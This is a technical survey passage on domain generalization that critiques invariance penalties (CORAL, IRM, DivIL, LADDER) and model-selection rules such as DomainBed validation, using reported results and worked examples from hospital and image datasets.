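In the sweep, 0.01 is the best weight when judged by target accuracy, which nobody has before deployment. The paper uses the same weight for its main results on five datasets and reports tuning only on training environments. That may be how the weight was chosen, but the sweep doesn't include accuracy on held-out pictures from the training styles, so it can't confirm that this procedure would pick 0.01. It also covers only one target and three training styles, and the best weight could be different for another target.

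### Stronger penalties with more environments

A second experiment in the same paper varies both the penalty weight and the number of training environments. It uses Rotated-Colored MNIST, in which environments differ in digit angle and in how well colour predicts the label. In the target environment, the digits are upright and their colour is unrelated to the label, so a model has to use shape. As in Colored MNIST, a quarter of the labels are wrong, which limits expected accuracy to 75%.

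The penalty here is CORAL, which measures how much the means and covariances of the features differ between environments. The total number of training examples stays fixed as the number of environments grows.

| CORAL weight | 5 environments | 9 environments | 13 environments | 17 environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 72.0% | 71.0% | 69.4% |
| 10 | 50.8% | 71.6% | 71.0% | 68.8% |
| 100 | 50.8% | 70.1% | 68.6% | 66.5% |
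| 250 | 50.9% | 68.8% | 67.8% | 63.7% |
| 500 | 50.8% | 64.9% | 66.2% | 59.8% |

Raising the penalty weight from 1 to 500 reduces target accuracy by almost ten points with 17 environments and by seven with nine. Fewer features are stable across a larger set of environments, so it makes sense that a strong penalty reduces accuracy more when there are more of them. Nguyen and colleagues prove a version of this, showing that if the best representation is exactly invariant within classes for every set of environments, adding environments can never increase the information it keeps about the label.

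That theorem does not fully explain the table. As the number of environments grows, each supplies fewer examples, which could reduce accuracy by itself. The experiment has no CORAL model with a penalty weight of zero, so it can't separate the two causes or show whether a small penalty is better than none. The mixture of experts' accuracy also fell slightly, from 75.3% with 9 environments to 73.5% with 17.

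With five environments, target accuracy is 50.8% in almost every run, whatever the penalty weight. A model that always gave the same answer would have the same accuracy in every run, as would one that always followed the colour. Target accuracy alone therefore can't show whether the representation has collapsed or depends on the spurious colour feature.

### Where the error comes from

Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, developed a way to tell such failures apart. They keep the trained representation fixed, train new final classifiers on it, and compare four error rates:

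- a is the model's error in the training environments.
- b is the lowest error in the test environment that any final classifier could reach on these features, even one trained with test labels.
- c is the test error of the best single classifier for the training and test environments together.
- d is the model's actual test error.

The test error is then the sum of four parts:

d = a + (b − a) + (c − b) + (d − c).

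Suppose the four error rates are 2%, 10%, 15% and 40%. Underfitting in training accounts for 2 percentage points. Another 8 arise because the features do not separate the classes well in the test environment, and 5 more because the classes occupy different places in training and test, so no single classifier suits both. The remaining 25 come from the final classifier, and a better one could remove them using the same features.

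With two balanced classes, a constant representation gives 50% for all four error rates, so its whole error counts as underfitting. A model that follows a spurious colour has a low training error, and its error appears in the later parts of the error decomposition.

Galstyan and colleagues measure invariance by how much better than chance a classifier can identify the environment from the features. They measure it once on the training environments alone and once with the unseen ones included, which shows whether invariance extends beyond training. They also prove that if a model makes no training errors and its features have class-conditional invariance across all environments, including the test ones, it makes no test errors. Their analysis assumes class proportions are the same in every environment. A constant representation satisfies the invariance condition, but the result doesn't apply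 to it because it makes training errors.

### Invariance that stops at the training environments

The breakdown of errors included a variant of Colored MNIST with five environments. In each environment, every digit has its own randomly chosen colour. Colour therefore identifies the digit perfectly within an environment, but the pairing of colours and digits changes from one environment to the next.

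All the methods, including ERM, produced features that could not be used to tell which training environment an image came from, though the unseen environments were still easy to identify from them. The features also still separated the digits within an unseen environment, but the final classifier put them in the wrong classes. Its error there was usually above 80%, which is worse than guessing at random among the dataset's three digits.

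One method, which penalizes the statistical dependence between features and environment as measured by HSIC, avoided this. At a penalty weight of 0.1, the error in unseen environments stayed above 70% throughout training. When the weight approached 1, invariance extended to those environments and their error fell to 9%, the same as the training error. At still larger weights, the features collapsed and the training error rose. Accuracy therefore rose and then fell as the weight grew, as it did on PACS, but the gain at intermediate weights was much larger. The best weight was about a hundred times larger than on PACS, but the two weights are not comparable because the penalties have different units.

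### Invariance with worse features

The other pattern appeared on Camelyon17, a collection of 450,000 small images of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals. The task is to detect tumours. Galstyan and colleagues trained on three hospitals, validated on a fourth and tested on the fifth. The features became about as invariant across the unseen hospitals as across the training ones, but this did not improve accuracy. In the models that performed well, the largest part of the error in an unseen hospital came from features that did not separate tumour from healthy tissue there. The degree of invariance did not correlate with the error.

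Even with ERM, which has no invariance penalty, the features became more alike across hospitals after the first few epochs and separated the classes in the test hospital less reliably. Removing the penalty would therefore not necessarily avoid the problem.

To see whether better features would help, the researchers trained only a final classifier on the fixed features of a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The hospital was easy to identify from these features. With ERM, the test error was 7.7%, compared with 28.7% for a network trained from scratch. Removing weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, lowered the 7.7% error to 7.0%. Training the final classifier with IRM gave an error of 8.1%.

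This is good evidence that a model can do well in a new hospital without invariant features. It is weaker evidence that invariance caused the poor features in the other networks, because the comparison also changed the architecture and added a large amount of training data. Galstyan and colleagues say the causal link is unclear. Their estimates are also imprecise, since one of their classifiers reached a validation error of 9.7%, below the estimated lower limit of 12.3%.

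Target accuracy also rose and then fell during training in the digit experiments of *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*. Different class proportions could explain that decline. Camelyon17 has equal class proportions by design, so the decline in accuracy there must have another cause.

### Over-invariance

One possible cause is that training discards some of the invariant features along with the spurious ones. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DivIL*, call this over-invariance. Suppose that both horns and body shape identify cows in every environment, and that either is enough in the training pictures. A model that keeps only the horns loses nothing in training, but it fails on a farm where the cows have none. Formally, a subset O of the invariant features Z is over-invariant if

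E[Y | O] = E[Y | Z] in training, but not in the test.

This definition does not involve a penalty, and the same mistake could occur with ERM. Penalties arguably make it worse because each additional feature could introduce differences between environments, so a strong penalty favours using few features.

The paper's simulation does not establish that IRMv1 or V-REx causes over-invariance. It has eight invariant features whose averages are 10 times the label, with standard deviations between 0.1 and 5. After training with IRMv1 or V-REx, the researchers set all the other inputs to zero and measured how strongly the network's representation responded to each group of features. The responses were uneven, which they interpret as over-invariance. But a sensible method might treat the features differently because some are more informative than others. A feature with a standard deviation of 0.1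 identifies the label almost perfectly, while one with a standard deviation of 5 is wrong about 2% of the time. The simulation also has no ERM network for comparison.

DivIL, the proposed remedy, adds a contrastive loss to the prediction loss and the invariance penalty, because telling examples apart requires more detail than predicting their labels. It also sets a fixed share of the features to zero when computing the contrastive loss, to make the model spread information across the others.

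| Test | Invariance method alone | With DivIL |
|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, IRM | 65.3% | 66.4% |
| Colored MNIST, V-REx | 67.1% | 67.5% |
| Colored MNIST, Fishr | 69.2% | 69.3% |
| Synthetic graphs with a strong spurious pattern | 59.6% | 66.9% |
| Colored MNIST converted to graphs | 41.4% | 46.3% |

The Fishr penalty compares gradients between environments. On Colored MNIST, the improvements are at most about one standard deviation, and Wang and colleagues tried twelve combinations of settings for the new terms. The improvements on graphs are larger but vary more, with a standard deviation of 11 points for DivIL on the converted digits.

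In the most informative experiment, the model learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and was then tested on sentences from different sources. On one of the two test sets, ERM reached 54.7%, the contrastive loss without any invariance term 57.1%, and the full method 59.2%. The differences were smaller on the other set, at 54.4%, 54.5% and 55.5%. On the first set, the contrastive loss therefore helped even without an invariance penalty to compensate for, and it also raised accuracy on sentences from the training sources. Richer features can evidently help by themselves, which is a simpler explanation than over-invariance for about half of the improvement on the first set.

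### Using features that vary

Another approach is to keep the features that reveal the environment and use them for a separate purpose. *Chaos Is a LADDER* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers problems where the right prediction for the same content changes between environments, as when hospitals use different diagnostic criteria.

LADDER learns two sets of features. Content features predict the label, and an adversarial penalty discourages them from encoding information about the environment. Style features do the opposite and identify the environment. LADDER then freezes both sets and trains a separate classifier on the content features for each training environment.

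At a new site, the method collects unlabelled inputs and measures the Wasserstein distance between their style features and those of each training environment. It keeps the nearest K environments and gives environment e a weight proportional to

exp(−dₑ / τ),

where dₑ is the distance and τ controls how quickly the weight falls. With τ = 1 and two environments at distances of 1 and 2, the weights are 73% and 27%. The prediction is the weighted average of the classifiers' outputs. Style affects only how much each classifier counts, so a logo in the corner of a scan cannot serve as direct evidence of disease.

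This should help when three things are true: the prediction rule really changes between environments, environments with similar styles have similar rules, and some training environments resemble the target. Jiang and colleagues work out a case in which the rule changes along a single scale. Suppose the target is at 0.8 on that scale, a fixed rule is at 0.5, and the weighted average of the training environments is at 0.7. The average is a third as far from the target, so its excess risk is at most

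(0.1 / 0.3)² = 1/9

of the fixed rule's, multiplied by a constant that depends on the loss. If all the training environments were below 0.6, however, no weighting could reach 0.8. And if the rule never changed, separate classifiers would have no advantage over a pooled one, and each would have less data to learn from.

Finding similar environments also becomes harder when styles vary in many ways. One term in the error bound is proportional to (K/E)^(1/d), where K is the number of nearest environments used, E is the number of training environments, and d is the number of dimensions along which style distributions vary. With K = 4 and E = 64, (K/E)^(1/d) is about 0.06 if d is 1 but 0.5 if d is 4.

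Jiang and colleagues tested LADDER on satellite images (FMoW) and camera-trap images of animals (iWildCam). The task in FMoW is to identify land use, and the environments are years. In iWildCam, the environments are locations. The macro F1 score weights every species equally, however rare.

| Method | Satellite accuracy | Camera-trap accuracy | Camera-trap macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 46.7% | 42.3% | 11.2% |
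| IRM | 46.7% | 34.6% | 6.2% |
| ARM-CML | 47.9% | 54.1% | 14.7% |
| LADDER with equal weights | 49.7% | 44.4% | 4.5% |
| LADDER | 50.2% | 61.7% | 11.6% |

ARM-CML is the fairest comparison for LADDER because both use unlabelled target images, while ERM and IRM do not. LADDER beats ARM-CML by 2.3 points on satellite images, but weighting the classifiers equally gives almost the same result. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the learned features and from averaging several classifiers, not from finding similar years.

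The weights matter much more on camera-trap images, where they add 17 points to accuracy. But macro F1 is only slightly higher than with ERM and lower than with ARM-CML, so the method mostly improves accuracy on common classes. Similar locations tend to have similar animals, and the weights may work largely by favouring classifiers that tend to predict the animals found at a given location.

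## Choosing a model when neither score is enough

Each combination of penalty weight, stopping point and random seed gives a different model, and practitioners have to choose one without labelled data from the target. The two obvious criteria are an invariance score and accuracy on held-out examples from the training environments. In the two-bit version of Colored MNIST, neither works alone, because the invariance scores cannot distinguish the constant predictor from the shape predictor, and choosing by validation accuracy gives ERM, which predicts from colour.

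Picking the most accurate of the perfectly invariant predictors would solve this example, but it doesn't always work. Kamath and colleagues construct a problem with two features, X₁ and X₂, each of which can be −1, 0 or 1. In every environment, the average label is 0.3·X₁ given X₁ alone and 0.3·X₂ given X₂ alone, so both features give exactly invariant predictors. X₁ is 0 a third of the time everywhere, while X₂ is 0 with probability ⅓ + 2θ, where θ varies between environments from −1/6 to ⅓. With half the squared error as the loss, the two predictors have losses of

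0.47 for X₁ and 0.47 + 0.09θ for X₂.

If θ is negative in every training environment, X₂ has a lower training loss than X₁. But when θ is close to ⅓, X₂ is almost always 0, so its predictor is nearly constant, with a loss of almost 0.5. A second invariance score would help here, because only X₁ has the same risk in every environment.

Neural networks have a similar problem. Kamath and colleagues trained networks on the original Colored MNIST with 100 randomly chosen settings. Overall, IRMv1 had a clearly lower test loss than ERM. But the network with the lowest IRMv1 training objective, using a penalty weight of one million, had a notably higher test loss than the constant 0. Adding the penalty to the selection criterion therefore did not make it reliable. One possible reason is memorization, which makes both the loss and the penalty small.

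Arjovsky and colleagues avoided this difficulty by using the test environment to choose a model. According to Kamath and colleagues, Arjovsky's team compared networks trained with different IRM settings by their lowest accuracy in any environment, including the test environment, and kept the network whose lowest accuracy was highest. IRM can therefore produce a network with 66.9% test accuracy, but this result doesn't show that anyone could have identified that network without test labels.

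### Three selection methods in DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that selecting a model is a learning problem in its own right, and that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. They built DomainBed, a software testbed, and used it to compare nine training methods on seven image datasets with three ways of selecting a model:

- **Training-domain validation** sets aside a fifth of the examples from each training environment and picks the model with the highest accuracy on all of them together. It assumes that the target resembles the training environments.
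- **Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation** trains a model without one of the training environments, tests it there, and repeats this for each environment. It then retrains on all of them with the settings that had the highest average accuracy. It assumes that the training environments and the target come from a common distribution of environments.
- **Test-domain validation**, also called oracle selection, picks the model with the highest accuracy on labelled examples from the target. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allowed one check for each of 20 settings and no early stopping, and they do not consider the results a valid benchmark.

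They tried 20 random settings for each method and target and repeated the whole study three times, which meant training 45,900 networks.

| Selection method | ERM, average of 7 datasets | IRM, average of 7 datasets | Best method, average of 7 datasets | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0% | 66.0% | 67.2% (CORAL) | 52.0% | 51.8% |
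| Leave one domain out | 63.8% | 62.9% | 64.7% (MMD) | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Test-domain validation | 68.9% | 69.2% | 69.4% (MMD) | 58.5% | 70.2% |

With any one selection method, no training method beat ERM's average by more than a percentage point. ERM did well partly because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz gave it a larger network, strong data augmentation and careful tuning. On PACS, for example, it reached 85.7%, compared with 84.5% for the best earlier result they found. The study shows that much of the published improvement over ERM depended on a weak version of ERM. It does not refute the earlier papers because, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note, the competing methods might also improve with similar care.

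The Colored MNIST results under training-domain validation are averages over three choices of target domain, so they look like random guessing even though accuracy varies widely between targets. On the hardest target, where colour reverses its relation to the label, DomainBed models selected this way are about 10% accurate. An average of 52% therefore means about 73% accuracy on the other two, whereas a constant would get about 50% on all three.

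Validating on a left-out environment did worse than training-domain validation, although it seems better suited to distribution shift. Most of the difference comes from Colored MNIST, which has only two training environments for each target. Leaving one out leaves a single environment for training, so there is nothing to compare it with when computing an invariance penalty. On the other six datasets, ERM's average was only 0.8 points lower with a left-out environment than with training-domain validation.

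### Tuning on the target

Selecting on the target raised IRM's accuracy on Colored MNIST from 51.8% to 70.2%, so the search had produced better models that training-domain validation did not select. This gain also explains IRM's apparent lead over ERM in the overall average. Without Colored MNIST, IRM's average with target selection is 1.8 points below ERM's.

*Fishr* (Ramé, Dancette and Cord, 2022) uses target selection for its main DomainBed results. Its penalty makes the variance of the loss gradients similar across environments. Fishr averaged 70.8% accuracy and ERM 68.7%, and Fishr did better than ERM on each of the five datasets of real images. However, Colored MNIST accounts for about three-quarters of the difference between the averages. On the other six datasets, Fishr averaged 71.1% and ERM 70.5%.

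These results show whether a training method can produce a good model within 20 tries. That is useful for research, because a method that fails even with target labels is unlikely to succeed without them. But a hospital can't use the results to choose which of its 20 models to install. Ramé and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion about DomainBed to cases where target samples are available for selection. The hospital could then also train on some of those samples, so a fair comparison would include ERM trained on the same additional data.

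### ERM in October 2026

ERM is still hard to beat when nobody tunes on the target. In *A Controlled Evaluation of Curvature-Inspired Scalar Feature Scaling for Domain Generalization*, Gupta and Sethi (2026) trained 384 networks, one for each combination of six versions of the training procedure, four datasets, four targets per dataset and four random seeds. They chose when to stop training using only the training environments. Their method rescales each training environment's features by a learned number and adds several penalties, one of which pulls the environments' average features together.

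| Dataset | ERM | Full method |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | 85.9% | 84.9% |
| VLCS (photographs from four image collections) | 77.2% | 76.4% |
| Office-Home | 70.2% | 68.5% |
| Terra Incognita (camera traps) | 47.1% | 44.2% |

The full method was 1.61 points worse on average, but Gupta and Sethi do not claim a real difference, because their main test gave a p-value of 0.125 (0.25 after correction for multiple tests). With only four datasets, 0.125 is the lowest p-value possible on this test, so no result could have been significant at the usual 5% level.

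The comparison is also weak evidence about the penalties. A control version with the same training procedure but no penalties or learned scaling scored 1.65 points below ERM, so nearly all of the difference seems to come from other details of the procedure, such as processing each environment's images separately. A programming error also kept one of the intended penalties at zero. The study is useful evidence about one package and ERM's strength as a baseline, but it does not test invariance methods in general.

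It also shows that validation accuracy in the training environments can help to choose between checkpoints of one training run. In 20 of 24 combinations of dataset and version, using it to choose a stopping point gave higher target accuracy than taking the last checkpoint, with an average improvement of about one point. Validation accuracy still fails badly when a spurious feature separates the candidates.

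### Selecting on a different environment

One compromise is to keep one environment out of training and use it only for choosing the model. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) tested this in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, using records from American intensive care units to predict whether a patient would die in hospital. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died gets a higher risk score than one who survived. A model that gives every patient the same score has an AUROC of 0.5.

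One input to the model was an artificial spurious feature, a copy of the outcome with some values flipped. The share of flipped values was 0%, 10% and 20% in the three training regions, 50% in the validation region and 90% in the target. With model selection on the training regions, ERM had an AUROC of 0.305 in the target, far worse than a constant predictor. Selecting on the validation region instead raised ERM's AUROC to 0.678 and IRM's from 0.347 to 0.733.

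This test favours the compromise, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately placed the validation region between the training regions and the target. The benefit depended on how misleading the spurious feature was. With flip rates of 20%, 30% and 40% in training, the two selection methods gave ERM nearly the same AUROC, 0.694 and 0.697. On the unmodified hospital records and two chest X-ray tasks, selecting ERM models on a separate environment gave slightly lower scores than selecting on the training environments. A held-out environment helps if the spurious relation that will fail in the target also fails there, but nobody can be sure of that in advance.

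### Subtracting variation from accuracy

Ye and colleagues combine the two criteria in a single score. By their error bounds, a model should keep most of its accuracy elsewhere if its validation accuracy is high and its variation, the difference between environments within a class, is low. Their selection rule has four steps:

1. Estimate the variation of each feature in the model and take the average, V.
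2. Measure the model's accuracy on held-out examples from the training environments.
3. Take all models whose accuracy is within 10 percentage points of the best, and calculate r₀, the standard deviation of their accuracies divided by the standard deviation of their V.
4. Choose the model with the highest value of accuracy − r₀ · V.

The ideal r₀ depends on how much variation grows outside the training environments, which is unknown. The estimate in step 3 only puts the two quantities on the same scale, so that being one standard deviation less accurate counts against a model as much as being one standard deviation more variable.

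The 10-point limit matters because a strong penalty can make some candidates collapse into constant models. Suppose 60% of patients are healthy in every training hospital, and the search produces three informative models and two constant ones.

| Model | Accuracy | V | Score with r₀ from the three informative models (0.47) | Score with r₀ from all five models (1.66) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
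| Intermediate | 0.88 | 0.20 | **0.79** | 0.55 |
| Most invariant | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Always "healthy" | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | **0.60** |
| Always "sick" | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The collapsed models are much less accurate than the others, which more than triples r₀. Variation is then penalized so heavily that the rule selects a constant representation. With the limit, the rule selects the intermediate model.

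A constant can still be chosen, because the limit applies only to the estimate of r₀ and step 4 still scores every model. If the informative models had accuracies of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.81 and variations of 0.30, 0.31 and 0.30, r₀ would be 7.8. All three scores would be negative, so step 4 would select the constant, which scores 0.60. Applying the same limit in step 4 would prevent this.

Another weakness of averaging over features is that a network can lower V by adding features that are always zero, which have no variation and don't change any prediction. The theory avoids this by using the largest variation of any weighted sum of the features, but Ye and colleagues found the average good enough in practice.

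They tested the rule by training 200 models for each target with ERM, IRM, CORAL and two other methods. In the table, "Validation accuracy alone" means validation accuracy on the training domains.

| Dataset | Validation accuracy alone | Accuracy − r₀ · V | Largest improvement on one target |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 84.91% | 86.57% | 3.52 points |
| Office-Home | 67.09% | 68.09% | 3.91 points |
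| VLCS | 75.69% | 76.32% | 2.15 points |

The rule chose a better model for nine of the twelve targets, a worse one for one, and the same one for the other two. This is encouraging, particularly because the rule used no target data. But in Office-Home a single target accounts for almost all of the improvement, and in VLCS a single target accounts for most of it. Each result also comes from a single choice from one set of models, without error bars, so another search could give a noticeably different average.

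### A trade-off curve that can be flat

Lyu, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *A principled approach to model validation in domain generalization*, also combine risk with a measure of invariance, and they offer a theorem to justify it. For a fixed final predictor w, they define T(r) as the smallest possible discrepancy between the training environment and an unseen one, if the training risk is at most r:

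T(r) = min d(P_unseen(Y, Z), P_train(Y, Z)) over representations g with R_train(w∘g) ≤ r,

where d is a measure of the difference between two distributions. They prove that T never increases as r grows, and that it is convex if d is. The first part is simple: a higher limit on risk allows more representations, so the smallest discrepancy can only fall or stay the same. The second part comes from mixing two representations, much like the coin toss on the information plane.

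They conclude that the risk and the discrepancy cannot be minimized at the same time. This does not follow, because a flat line is also convex and never increases. Suppose the input determines the label by the same rule in both environments, and the representation maps each class to its own point, which w labels correctly. The risk is then minimal. Z depends only on the label, so the joint distributions of Y and Z differ only as much as the label proportions do. For standard measures such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, no representation can have a smaller discrepancy, so this representation minimizes both quantities and T is flat.

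A real trade-off can arise if the useful features are noisy and unstable, or if the discrepancy compares features but not labels. The theorem does not show when this happens, and it concerns the discrepancy with an unseen environment, which nobody can measure during model selection.

The practical rule therefore uses the discrepancy between training environments. It picks the model with the lowest value of

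0.8 · (validation cross-entropy) + 0.2 · (MMD between training environments).

The weight of 0.2 is a heuristic, though Lyu and colleagues report similar performance for weights between 0.1 and 0.3. For two equally common classes, a constant representation has a cross-entropy of 0.693 and an MMD of zero, so its total is 0.555. A model with a cross-entropy of 0.4 has a lower total if its MMD is below about 1.17.

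Before applying the formula, they sort the checkpoints of each training run by cross-entropy and keep those between the 5th and 50th percentiles. This removes the worst half of each run, but the limit is relative, so if a run collapses early and stays collapsed, nearly half of its checkpoints still pass.

They compared this rule with training-domain validation for 12 training methods.

| Dataset | Methods for which the new rule did better | Average accuracy, training-domain validation | Average accuracy, new rule |
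|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 7 of 12 | 84.4% | 84.0% |
| VLCS | 8 of 12 | 78.0% | 78.5% |
| Colored MNIST, reversed colours | 9 of 12 | 10.2% | 11.4% |

On PACS, the rule helped more methods than it hurt, but it reduced average accuracy because the losses were larger than the gains. Seven wins out of twelve is also weak evidence, since twelve flips of a fair coin give at least seven heads 39% of the time.

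The new rule wins most often on Colored MNIST, but the models it selects there are the least useful. The best result was 15.6% with V-REx, up from 10.2%. The task has two equally common classes, so a constant prediction would be right about 50% of the time, far more often than any of these models. Better candidates were probably available. IRM's 70.2% in DomainBed is an average over three targets. Even if IRM reached the 90% and 80% that colour allows on the two easier targets, it must have reached at least about 40% on the third, where the colour correlation is reversed. The new rule used the same search settings and chose an IRM model with 10.9%.

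### Measuring invariance directly

Tang and Liu (2024), in *CRIC*, argue that accuracy on one test set is a poor way to judge an invariance method, and propose a score for the representation itself. It is based on reweighting. Let ρ(x) be the probability of input x in environment e divided by its probability in environment e′. Weighting the examples from e′ by ρ makes their inputs look like those from e. Now define

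q(e, e′) = Eₑ′[ρ(X) · Eₑ′[Y | Z]],

which is the average label we would expect in e if the relation between features and label were the same as in e′. With predictive invariance, this equals the actual average label in e, which is q(e, e). The score, CRIC, adds up the squared differences between q(e, e′) and q(e, e) over all pairs of environments, and divides by the same sum for the unprocessed input. Zero is perfect, and ERM scores 1 by definition.

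Tang and Liu say that a representation that is always zero gets a perfect score, but under their definition this is true only if the average label is the same everywhere. If 50% of patients in hospital A and 90% in hospital B are sick, a constant representation gives q(A, B) = 0.9 and q(A, A) = 0.5, so it does not get a perfect score.

Their estimate of the score is more forgiving, because it replaces Eₑ′[Y | Z] with the output of one trained model f, shared by all environments. A constant then always scores zero with exact weights and enough data. But so does every other model, because reweighting gives

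Eₑ′[ρ(X) · f(X)] = Eₑ[f(X)]

for any function f, invariant or not. The denominator goes to zero for the same reason. In a finite sample, the estimate therefore compares one model's sampling and weighting errors with another's, and these errors tend to be smaller for a model whose predictions are close to zero. On American stock-market data, the estimated score was 0.168 for IRMv1 and 0.021 for V-REx in the training years. That could mean that V-REx learned a more invariant representation, or only that it made smaller predictions. Estimating the average label given Z separately in each environment would avoid the problem.

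A sound estimate of invariance would still need to be combined with accuracy. Tang and Liu considered adding a weighted invariance score to the prediction error, but they found no weight that would suit all datasets because the size of the score varies too much between them. They suggest treating error and invariance as separate objectives and accepting any model on the Pareto front. They consider the choice among those models a matter of human preference.

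### A worked procedure

Data from another environment can inform that preference. Suppose a team trains five models on data from three hospitals and uses data from a fourth to choose among them. In all four hospitals, 60% of patients are healthy. The validation figures come from held-out patients in the three training hospitals, and the risk is cross-entropy.

| Model | Validation accuracy | Validation risk | Variation | Accuracy in the fourth hospital |
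|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 60% | 0.67 | 0 | 60% |
| 1 | 61% | 0.67 | 0.01 | 60% |
| 2 | 92% | 0.22 | 0.30 | 57% |
| 3 | 88% | 0.33 | 0.22 | 72% |
| 4 | 89% | 0.29 | 0.18 | 75% |
| 5 | 84% | 0.40 | 0.10 | 79% |

The team first sets an accuracy floor above the constant's 60%. With 1,000 validation patients, the standard error of that 60% is about 1.5 points, so a floor of 65% leaves a reasonable margin. This removes model 1, which has almost perfect invariance because its representation is nearly constant. Checking the floor separately in each training hospital is also worthwhile, since a good average can hide a hospital where the model does no better than a constant.

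Next, the team plots risk against variation for the remaining models. Risk works better than accuracy here because a penalty can destroy a model's confidence without changing its yes-or-no answers. Model 3 has higher risk and higher variation than model 4, so model 4 dominates it and the team drops it. Differences smaller than the sampling error should not count. It is also safer to drop a model only if it is worse on several invariance scores, because the IRMv1 penalty alone would have ruled out the truly invariant predictor in the linear IRM example.

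Models 2, 4 and 5 remain, and since risk and variation aren't enough to choose between them, we can compare how they perform at the fourth hospital. Model 2 has the highest validation accuracy but does worse than the constant at this hospital, while model 5 does best. If the fourth hospital supplies 500 patients, the four-point gap between models 4 and 5 is only about 1.5 standard errors, treating their errors as independent. Model 5 is still the natural choice because it also has lower variation than model 4.

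The 79% is a slightly optimistic estimate for a new hospital, since the team used the same patients to choose the model. Testing on a fifth hospital would give a fairer estimate. Teams with few environments can rotate the one they hold out, but each rotation trains on fewer environments. With only two, holding one out leaves a single training environment, which makes an invariance penalty meaningless. The held-out hospital should also differ from the others in the ways the team expects the target to, for example by using another make of scanner.

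Finally, the team reports the constant's score next to the chosen model's, using the same metric and patients. The constant has to come from the training data: the most common class for accuracy, the class proportions for cross-entropy, or the average label for squared error. If no model had beaten the constant in the fourth hospital, the team would have no evidence that any would be useful in a fifth, and labelling some patients from the target would probably help more than further tuning.
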